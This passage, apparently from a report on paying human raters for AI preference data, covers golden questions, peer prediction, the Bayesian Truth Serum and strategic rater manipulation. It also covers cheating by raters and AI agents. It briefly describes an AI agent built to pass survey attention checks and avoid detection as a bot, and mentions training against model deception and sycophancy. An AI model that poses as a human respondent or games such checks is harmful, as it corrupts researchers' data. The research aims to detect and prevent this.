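Suppose that the company uses 100 clear golden questions and sets the pass mark at 80. A fully attentive rater is practically certain to pass, but someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still passes 96% of the time, so raters have little incentive to read every pair. If the company raises the pass mark to 95 to prevent this, fully attentive raters fail 38% of the time through bad luck. To keep raters attentive, the pass mark must be close enough to their usual score that slacking could lose them the bonus, but then attentive raters could also lose it through bad luck.

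Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, for a rule that keeps raters as attentive as the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks no faster than about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore cuts the variance only by a factor of about four. The remaining variance costs the company money because people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept an uncertain bonus.

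Instead of setting a pass mark, companies could pay for each golden question that a rater gets right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show that the company's loss from not being able to see attention then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of golden questions, so ten times as many questions cut it to a tenth. No other payment rule reduces the loss faster. A rater who has already missed two golden questions also still gains by getting the third right. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark gives the company firmer control over how attentive raters will be.

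### What makes a good golden question

A golden question should have an answer that attentive people agree on. It should also look like the other questions, because raters who can spot it will be careful only there. Raters can also spot golden questions when a small set is reused. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a 2021 paper, notes that workers may flag the ones that keep coming back. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

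The team finds suitable pairs cheaply by picking those on which an existing reward model is most certain which answer people would prefer. It suggests that experts then remove the bad pairs. In most of the six preference datasets the team examined, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about.

This method has two weaknesses. The reward model learned from earlier raters, so if they favoured long answers, its most confident predictions may be on pairs where one answer is much longer. A new rater could then earn the bonus by picking the longer answer without reading either. The two requirements also conflict, because the clearest pairs tend to be easier than the rest, and someone who skims may get them right while missing an invented statute in a harder pair. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats inattentive raters as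 guessing at random.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

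| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better. But with seven pairs to judge, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one extra right answer per person. The two gaps differ by about 0.3 of an answer, which could easily be chance with so few people. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. It tests whether golden questions can identify good raters. The evidence that such a bonus improves work still comes from tasks like proofreading.

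### Who decides the right answer?

The main objection to golden questions is that they reward agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Suppose a developer's expert prefers brisk answers 80% of the time and a rater prefers warm ones 80% of the time. Even if both read every pair carefully, they will agree on only 32%, while a rater who guesses will agree with the expert on 50%. The bonus would therefore favour the guesser over the careful rater, and a rater who wanted the money would do best to imitate the expert.

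Developers can avoid such pairs by limiting golden questions to clear cases, such as an answer that gets a deadline wrong or explains how to smuggle a weapon, where a wrong choice is much more likely to reflect carelessness than taste. This largely answers the objection to the test itself, but the bonus can still influence the other labels because raters don't know which questions are golden. If they think the developer likes brisk answers, they may choose brisk answers throughout to be safe. Telling raters that the bonus depends only on clear errors might reduce this.

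Raters may also disagree about cases that seem clear. The calculation with ten questions assumes that an attentive rater has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the same 5% of raters miss every question instead, perhaps because they come from a country with different norms about what is offensive, they will fail however carefully they read. A developer who drops them will get more consistent data from a less representative group.

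Contested pairs need a check that doesn't rely on an answer key. Peer prediction compares raters with one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead propose checking whether each rater is consistent. The developer shows a rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two choices match. Someone who guesses will match half the time, while an attentive person should nearly always match, even if nobody else shares their taste.

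If attentive people match their earlier choice 95% of the time, half-attentive people will match it 72.5% of the time. These rates are the same as for the clear golden questions above, so ten repeated pairs would distinguish the two groups just as well. Checking raters against an expert takes far more work. On three of the four preference datasets the team studied, even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels from each rater to judge their attention reliably. The team notes that a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

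The advantage shrinks if attentive people often change their minds when two answers are close. If they give the same answer twice only 70% of the time, half-attentive people will do so 60% of the time, and ten repeats will be too few to reliably tell the two groups apart. Raters may also remember a pair and repeat their earlier choice, so the developer has to space the repeats well apart.

A more serious problem is that the self-consistency check detects random noise but misses the systematic bias of a rater who follows a lazy rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times, and a bonus for consistency would encourage them to keep doing it. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing would catch a rater who always clicks the left-hand one, but not one who goes by length.

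## Can people be paid to be honest when there is no right answer?

The simplest way to pay for judgements without an answer key is to reward raters for agreeing with each other. A developer might show each pair of answers to two people and give both a ten-cent bonus if they make the same choice. This discourages guessing, because people who guess agree only half the time. But it also gives raters a reason to report what they expect others to say.

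Suppose raters earn a 10-cent bonus for matching another rater, and one rater prefers answer A but expects 70% of the others to choose B. Reporting A earns 3 cents on average and reporting B earns 7. If 40% of raters prefer A and all of them reason this way, every label will favour B. Honest labels would have split 60 to 40, giving a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Unanimous labels instead push the gap as wide as training allows. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they would have the same incentive.

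Agreement can also decide who gets the work. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI compared applicants' judgements with those of its own researchers when it chose raters for InstructGPT, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. An applicant who wanted the job had a reason to guess what the researchers liked. On the paper's reading, OpenAI wanted raters to extend its researchers' judgement to more answers. Agreement is a sensible test for that purpose, but a poor one for a developer who wants to know what the raters think.

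Peer prediction still compares raters with one another but is designed to avoid pressuring them to conform. Most of the results are theorems, which typically show that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can earn more by lying if everyone else is honest. Far fewer studies have tested whether people behave as the theorems assume.

### Paying for a good prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave the method its name. In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer should suspect that the product is bad, but there is still a 54% chance that it will please the next buyer. A bonus for matching the next review would therefore reward the disappointed buyer for claiming to be pleased.

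Under peer prediction, the company instead uses the first buyer's report to predict the second buyer's, and pays the first buyer according to how good the prediction turns out to be. If the first buyer reports disappointment, the company puts the chance of a pleased second buyer at 54%. If the first buyer reports being pleased, it puts the chance at 71%. One suitable payment rule is

score = ln(probability the company gave to what the second buyer reported)

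The disappointed buyer sees a 54% chance that the next person will be pleased, so an honest report leads the company to the prediction the buyer thinks is correct. The buyer's expected score is then 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46, or −0.69. Claiming to be pleased lowers it to 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29, or −0.75. Honesty pays better even though the buyer thinks the next person will probably disagree. The company can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up owing money, and scale up all the scores so that forming a careful opinion is worth the effort.

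Buyers don't have to calculate anything, but they have to accept the company's figures and trust it to calculate correctly. The company has to know how often good and bad products please people, and if tastes differ, it has to know this for each type of buyer. A developer collecting preference labels would have to know how often each kind of rater likes each kind of answer, which is much of what it hired the raters to find out.

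The rule also works less well when raters know something about each other. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grants panel who has some idea of how the computer scientists will see a proposal. If the panel collects only one rating from each member, the economist may earn more by shifting hers toward the computer scientists' view. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for both the economist's own opinion and how the proposal looks from the other discipline.

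### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

A rule from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, needs almost none of this background knowledge. Suppose two raters judge the same pair of answers, and each also judges another pair that the other never sees. In the simplest version of the rule, the reward for the shared pair is

reward = (1 if they agree on the shared pair) − (1 if their choices on the two unrelated pairs match)

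If both raters always click answer 1, they agree on the shared pair but also match on the unrelated ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If they flip coins, they match half the time on both shared and unrelated pairs, so they again earn 0 on average. Suppose instead that both read carefully and pick the better answer 80% of the time, and that answer 1 is better in half the pairs. They agree on 68% of shared pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns 0.18 per pair on average. The developer then multiplies the reward by a sum large enough to make careful reading worthwhile.

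The average reward shrinks when one verdict is nearly always right. If raters check for safety and 90% of answers are safe, the same two careful raters earn only about 0.06 points per answer, because they would often agree by chance. The developer would have to pay roughly three times as much per point to get the same care.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The proof assumes that every task has a true answer, even if nobody can check it, and that raters who try are more likely than not to find it. Those assumptions are reasonable when raters judge the deadline in the answer about a landlord's deposit, but much less reasonable when they judge its tone. As before, a rater who usually prefers brisk answers will agree with raters who usually prefer warm ones on only 32% of pairs. That rater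 loses 0.18 per pair by being honest, but would earn 0.18 per pair by reporting the opposite of every true preference. So the rule removes the reward for blind agreement, but raters whose taste is consistently in the minority still earn more by hiding it.

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise comparisons, the form that most preference labels take. If a rater reports that answer A beats answer B, the developer checks how a second rater compared B with another answer, C, and how a third rater compared A with C. The first rater gets a bonus if the second chose C over B, and pays an equal penalty if the third chose C over A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A, so an honest report earns money on average. This works if raters roughly agree on how the answers rank, so it is another rule that suits differences in quality better than differences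 in taste.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004 for questions of opinion, where there may be no truth beyond what each person thinks. Everyone gives two responses: their own answer, and a prediction of how many people will choose each option. The first part of the payment depends on how common an answer is relative to these predictions:

information score = ln(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

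The predictions are averaged geometrically, by averaging their logarithms. Suppose 40% of raters choose A and the average prediction was 30%. Everyone who chose A scores ln(4/3), about +0.29. B got 60% when the average prediction was 70%, so everyone who chose B scores ln(6/7), about −0.15. An agreement bonus would have paid more for choosing B, the majority answer.

The Serum rewards answers that are more common than people expected, whether or not they are minority answers. If people had predicted 50% for A, the 40% who chose it would have scored −0.22. In theory, your honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than expected, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Raters who prefer A might predict that 40% will choose it, while those who prefer B predict 25%, for an average close to 30%. Someone who prefers A therefore has reason to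 think that the others underestimate how popular A is.

The second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions:

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(own prediction / actual share)

A perfect prediction scores 0, and any other prediction scores below 0. Predicting 30% and 70% when the actual shares are 40% and 60% lowers the score by only about 0.02, so in this example most of the payment depends on the rater's own answer.

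The company no longer needs to know in advance how opinions are distributed, but it still has to assume that raters start from the same background beliefs and that those who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it. It also needs many raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the guarantee holds only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit, and that with just three people honesty can stop being the best choice. NVIDIA's dataset had three to five verdicts per pair. Paying a hundred people to judge every pair would be far too expensive, though it might make sense for a few important questions, such as how blunt a chatbot should be about a user's bad business plan. The Serum, like every rule of this kind, also assumes that raters have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often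 don't.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out other equilibria, and some of them pay better. In the product example, suppose all buyers say they are pleased, whatever happened. The company predicts a pleased second buyer with 71% probability, and the second buyer always reports being pleased, so it pays everyone ln 0.71, or −0.34. Honest buyers average about −0.63. A buyer who truthfully reported disappointment while the others said they were pleased would score ln 0.54, or −0.62, so nobody gains by switching to honesty alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite earlier research that found the same problem in other peer-prediction rules. It also affects a later version of the Serum for small groups, where giving the same answer throughout earns the highest possible reward.

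Miller and colleagues offer several defences against collusion. The company can make the payments add up to a fixed total, so that raters can't all gain at its expense. It can choose which raters to compare only after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two friends to cooperate. It can also look for suspicious patterns and have an outside expert check the product.

The subtraction rule deals with the problem more directly because giving the same answer every time earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that if there is any chance that each task has a trusted rater who will try hard and answer honestly, the only equilibrium is essentially the one in which everyone makes an effort and is honest. The developer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

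But this proof assumes that the choices of a rater who makes no effort have nothing to do with the answers. In preference labelling, a lazy rater can pick the longer answer. If everyone does that, they agree on every shared pair and match on about half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 0.5 per pair. That is nearly three times the 0.18 that careful raters earned in the example above. Raters don't need to coordinate, because length is an obvious shortcut that they can find on their own. A developer who adopted this rule without controlling for length could end up paying for a bias toward longer answers, which a check of each rater's consistency also misses. Matching the answers in each pair by length would remove this shortcut, though raters may find others, such as choosing the answer with more bullet points.

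### What people do when the rule is real

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared a range of social and financial incentives for Mechanical Turk workers who examined a website and answered questions about its content. The Bayesian Truth Serum and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers improved accuracy the most, while most of the other schemes had weak effects.

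A crude penalty for disagreement was one of the two best schemes, which is awkward for the theory. It probably worked because the questions had right answers, so a worker who tried to predict what careful colleagues would say would also tend to be correct. Both schemes combined money with a reason to think about how other people would respond, which may have been enough to make workers look at the website again. The experiment is decent evidence that such schemes can increase effort, but it can't show that they protect unpopular opinions, because the researchers measured accuracy against an answer key.

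Two other studies come closer to testing honesty. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items on a list they recognised, including some that did not exist. People whose pay depended on the Serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found that the Serum improved honesty in large online surveys where the researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed overall. Participants in both studies were tempted to exaggerate or cheat, which differs from the temptation a rater may feel to side with the majority. Still, the results suggest that people can respond to the Serum without understanding the mathematics.

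Explaining the mathematics may even do harm. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. If a student reported q, the probability of winning $8 was

1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue

Suppose the true chance of red is 80%. A student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% makes the chances 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Under this rule, honesty always gives the best overall chance of winning, but a small lie lowers it only slightly and makes the worse outcome look much less bad.

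The researchers told every student that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of its reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the group that did not see these numbers. The gap was wider when the true chance was not 50%, at 52.8% compared with 20.3%. False reports in the informed group also tended to move toward 50%. One student mostly reported 50%, explaining that this gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

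False reports fell to 32.5% among students given a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning, but the drop was not statistically significant. Students in another group started without the numbers but saw after each round what their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In a 2024 review of such experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the same team concludes that the most popular ways of paying for honest beliefs discourage honesty.

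This study tested a scoring rule on known odds, not peer prediction. But peer prediction relies on similar scoring rules, and it also requires people to believe that strangers will be honest. The result suggests telling raters that honesty pays and leaving out the formula, but this may not work with people who label for a living, because they see what they earn, as the students in the last group did, and can draw their own conclusions. Miller and colleagues also anticipated that honest raters would sometimes lose money through bad luck and might blame their honesty.

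Most peer-prediction rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. That is not enough if the developer pays a bonus only to raters who reach a threshold, as with golden questions, because a rater may then care more about reaching it than about the average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a rule for questions with two possible answers under which an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any threshold. This guarantee is stronger in theory, but the rule that Danz and colleagues tested already made honesty best for anyone who wanted the highest chance of a prize, and many students still misreported.

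### Scoring models instead of people

Training adjusts language models toward whatever scores well, so they don't have to understand a payment rule or trust the company behind it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train them. One model answers a question, and a second model tries to predict what a third will answer. The first model's score depends on how much its answer helps with that prediction, on the theory that truthful, informative answers help more than deceptive ones. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to try to make a model less inclined to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The Serum needs many responses, which are easy to get from a model.

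This avoids the problem of explanation and most of the problem of numbers, but not the problem of shared shortcuts. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and an answer that repeats a common mistake helps predict what the other models will say. These methods also measure what models report, so they can't replace human raters when the developer wants to know what people prefer.

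### Raters who want to change the model

All of these rules assume that raters care only about their pay. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that the theory standardly assumes people benefit from the payment and not from how someone uses their report. But raters of AI answers may care a good deal about the result. A rater with strong political views, for example, might want the chatbot to share them and could label dishonestly to make that happen.

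*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that ordinary preference learning can reward this. When raters differ in ways that the reward model's data doesn't capture, the model's scores behave like a Borda count, a voting method that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose five raters each compare three answers in pairs. Three rank the answers B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C.

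| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The two who like A best say that C beats B | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The two raters each change one label, ranking C above B, although nobody thinks C is better. This moves their favourite, A, from second place to first. Checking the pairs that include A would not reveal the false labels, because the raters labelled those pairs honestly.

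*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing methods are open to such manipulation and that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, do unlimited damage to how well the model serves the group. It proposes fitting a separate estimate to each rater's labels and taking the median. A rater whose estimate is already on one side of the median can't pull it further that way by exaggerating. But the median also ignores strong feelings that are sincere. The paper proves that, with k raters, any method that makes honesty every rater's best choice can, in the worst case, produce a model k times worse for the group than the best possible one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between honest reports and the quality of the final model. With many raters and enough data, the median method should come close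 to the best model, so the worst case may be rare.

These theorems describe what raters could gain, but they aren't evidence that paid raters do this. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) criticises existing training pipelines for ignoring strategic crowd workers, but a crowd worker who supplies a few hundred labels out of a million has almost no influence and usually doesn't know how the developer will combine them. Even a small payment for honesty should outweigh the appeal of steering the model for such a worker. Miller and colleagues show that a company can raise its payments enough to outweigh an outside interest of any given size, though it has to guess the size and pay everyone accordingly. That becomes expensive when a developer relies on a small panel of experts to train a grader, because each expert has more influence and may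 have a professional stake in what the model recommends.

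## How much cheating does payment attract?

Peer prediction guards against people who lie whenever lying earns them more money. Most people are more honest than that, even when nobody could catch them. Economists measure this by asking people to roll a die in private and report the number, with more money for higher numbers. They can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, and if everyone lied to earn as much as possible, the average would be 6.

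### Lying when nobody can check

In 2011, Suri, Goldstein and Mason paid Mechanical Turk workers according to the die rolls they reported. The average report was higher than the 3.5 expected from honest workers, but well below 6. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a six-sided die, that means an average report of about 4.1. This average could result from a quarter of people claiming a six whatever they rolled, or from a larger number adding a point or two.

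Higher stakes don't seem to make people less honest. The pattern in the combined studies held when the payoffs were 500 times larger and when people reported up to 50 times in a row. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) ran a similar experiment with 560 people, who lied less when the stakes were very high. So a developer who raises a bonus from ten cents to a dollar has little reason to fear that honest raters will start lying.

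Whether a lie would look suspicious matters more. In one experiment, Abeler and colleagues had people draw from an urn and say whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim earned the same money in both cases, but it was easier to believe when most people won. People also lied less when a computer recorded the draw, even though liars faced no penalty. The team concludes that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The desire to be seen as honest does little to protect preference labels, because a rater can plausibly prefer either answer.

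These experiments don't show what kind of people payment attracts. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could decide whether to take part after learning the rules, but people who answer an advertisement for paid work have made that decision. Payment can attract a lot of cheating without making any honest person less honest. If 2% of people are willing to cheat for a living and each of them applies for 50 jobs, while everyone else applies for one, about half of all applications will come from cheats.

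A current experiment should help to separate these effects. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to recruit about 3,000 people through Prolific for tasks that include data labelling, and to measure how many use AI to do them. The team varies base pay between advertisements, which can affect who joins, and varies the bonus between individuals within each advertisement, so differences between bonus groups should mostly reflect how people behave after joining. The trial is due to run until the end of December 2026.

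### Lying to qualify

Payment also gives people a reason to lie about who they are. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies in which a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers misstated facts about themselves, such as their demographics or the products they owned, in order to qualify. Some saw the criteria in the advertisement, while others worked them out after being turned away.

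Even if few people lie, they can dominate a sample of a rare group. Suppose 10,000 people apply to be raters, and 3% of those who don't belong to the group the developer wants say that they do:

| Group wanted | Real members | Impostors | Impostors' share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Nurses | 500 | 285 | 36% |
| Tax lawyers | 100 | 297 | 75% |

The same 3% of outsiders lie in every row, but tax lawyers are so rare that impostors outnumber them three to one. If real tax lawyers choose the legally correct answer 80% of the time and impostors choose it half the time, that answer wins only 58% of the comparisons. If the impostors are drawn to confident mistakes and choose the correct answer only 40% of the time, it wins only half, and the real lawyers' preference for it disappears from the results. Recruiting more people doesn't help, since the impostors' share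 stays the same.

Surveys of rare behaviour have the same problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2020 study in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Replication attempts found serious problems with the quality of the data. Respondents who give poor data tend to say yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes qualifies them for more studies. When almost nobody drinks bleach, careless or dishonest yeses can easily outnumber true ones.

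A developer can make this kind of lying harder by asking applicants their occupation before revealing which occupations it wants. Chandler and Paolacci's results suggest that this works less well on people who have failed to qualify once and can try again. Checking a professional licence is safer, but it costs more and isn't possible for groups that have no register, such as typical chatbot users.

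### Handing the work to a chatbot

A rater who really is a tax lawyer may still get a chatbot to do the work. For an early estimate of how often workers do this, Veselovsky and colleagues hired 44 Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words each. According to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, a news article about the study, a classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at least a 50% chance of coming from ChatGPT, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

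For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen text from a language model in those responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that newer researchers often miss such text. The survey doesn't measure how many responses came from a language model, because a researcher who has spotted one suspicious answer counts the same as one who has spotted hundreds.

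The researchers mostly relied on their own judgement. Twenty-eight of the 44 had noticed an AI-like writing style, and the same number had noticed suspiciously fast work. Seventeen rejected submissions, and seven withheld payment. Some of the workers they suspected may have been honest people who write quickly or in a bland style.

Some people who train AI for a living also use chatbots to do the work. A 2026 New Scientist report, quoted by the forum user Infrapink, describes a trainer who felt no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. Another trainer did the same at Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that "tons" of people had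 been caught. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that trainers use chatbots and that companies dismiss people for it, but they don't give a rate.

Payment only partly explains cheating. Piece rates reward speed, and time limits and low pay can add to the temptation. But nine of the 155 researchers Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. They had found it through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, not a website for paid work. Nobody had told them not to use AI, so this wasn't cheating, but it shows that some people will hand a writing task to AI even when they aren't doing it for a living. A contractor who lost their job told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and didn't enjoy the work.

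Chatbot use probably does more harm when raters write answers than when they choose between them. If one rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, two honest raters can outvote them. But when a rater writes an example answer, the chatbot in training may learn to imitate every sentence, and the developer may have no second version to compare it with. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research that found text from language models is less varied than people's writing and can omit less common views. If a developer pays 50 lawyers to explain how they would advise a tenant and 20 of them paste in a chatbot's reply, the developer loses much of the variety it paid for.

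Chatbots also save more time on writing than on choosing between answers, though reading two long answers takes time as well. The harm to preference labels could still be serious if many raters use the same chatbot to choose, because its mistakes would become a systematic bias. These raters would agree with one another and do well on clear golden questions, so they would pass the usual checks. This kind of cheating is harder to spot because a click has no writing style, which may be one reason nearly all the evidence concerns text.

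### Are AI agents taking paid surveys?

Another worry is that AI agents will take paid surveys on their own. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and gave consistent answers throughout a survey. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

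This experiment shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Westwood thinks some AI fraud is occurring but says nobody has measured it precisely. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but argue that it is much harder for an agent to join a recruitment company's panel, build up a credible history there and take repeated surveys without arousing suspicion. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

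*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Gordon told Retraction Watch, a website that reports on problems in research, that the flagged responses showed poor comprehension and little consistency, whereas three chatbots the team tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Most of the suspect responses therefore probably came from the simple automated scripts that have been a problem in online surveys for decades, rather than from modern chatbots.

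Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors work for the company and a third once advised it, while the academics on the team said Prolific had not paid them. The results also suit Prolific's business. The study found that direct panels, the category Prolific belongs to, gave better data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere, and cost less once researchers had discarded bad responses.

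Outsiders cannot check the detector, which was one of Westwood's objections after he declined an invitation to join the project. In the company's own test, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With so few surveys, its false-alarm rate could still be around 2%, enough to account for every response it flagged outside Mechanical Turk. It could also miss agents unlike those it was tested on. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who did not release the code for his agent. He had a good reason, since anyone could have used it to commit fraud, but other researchers still cannot repeat his test.

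*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher figures using different tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science, verified humans failed these tests about 2% of the time, compared with 6% for respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch (another recruitment company) and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If real people on the platforms fail at the same rate as the verified humans, and agents always fail, then about 4%, 8% and 39% of respondents were agents. These estimates are too high if ordinary paid respondents are more careless than the verified humans, and too low if some agents pass.

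Both studies found by far the most suspect responses on Mechanical Turk. Their results differ for the better-run platforms, but neither study suggests that agents have taken those over. Any estimate may soon be out of date. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Whatever the true rate of cheating, payment is the obvious reason to automate answers to a survey about shopping habits. One dishonest response earns a dollar or two, which hardly justifies writing a program, but the program becomes worthwhile if it can collect that fee thousands of times.

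### Cheating as a business

People can also organise cheating without automation. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data, which many researchers had blamed on bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the team showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and those with poor records gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, 96% of the time. The team then invited suspected bots to video interviews and found people, many of whom spoke little English. It also found online groups where people shared advice on getting into surveys, and posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. Litman too has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company sells access to vetted respondents, but the interviews are direct evidence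 that at least some supposed bots were human.

A similar trade exists in accounts for training AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on platforms including Outlier. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so a European or American account is worth much more than an Indian one. Some account holders split the pay with someone in a poorer country who does all the work. A worker in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half.

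The size of this trade is hard to estimate. The group the reporters joined had about 1,000 members, but some sellers were swindlers, including one who took $100 from a reporter and never handed over an account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies identities, looks for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts where necessary.

People rent Canadian accounts because pay differs between countries, so payment alone doesn't explain the trade in accounts. Equal pay for equal work would remove much of the reason for it. The work done through a rented account may be good, since a skilled mathematician in Nairobi can check a proof as well as one in Toronto. But a developer who wants to know how polite Canadians expect a chatbot to be will get a Kenyan's opinion labeled as Canadian, and tests of effort or attention won't reveal the mistake.

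Labelling companies can also fail to stop bad work that is barely disguised. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about a Scale AI programme called Bulba Experts, which was meant to supply Google with work by specialists. According to Futurism's summary of the documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning. Many of them still got paid. Payment may have attracted these people, but paying them without checking their work first let them keep going.

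Stricter checks can also penalize honest raters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible company files that listed some contractors as cheats and others as mistakenly banned. When cheats are rare, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 raters cheat, and a check catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. A company that dismissed everyone flagged would remove 180 cheats and 490 honest raters.

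### Cheating that isn't about money

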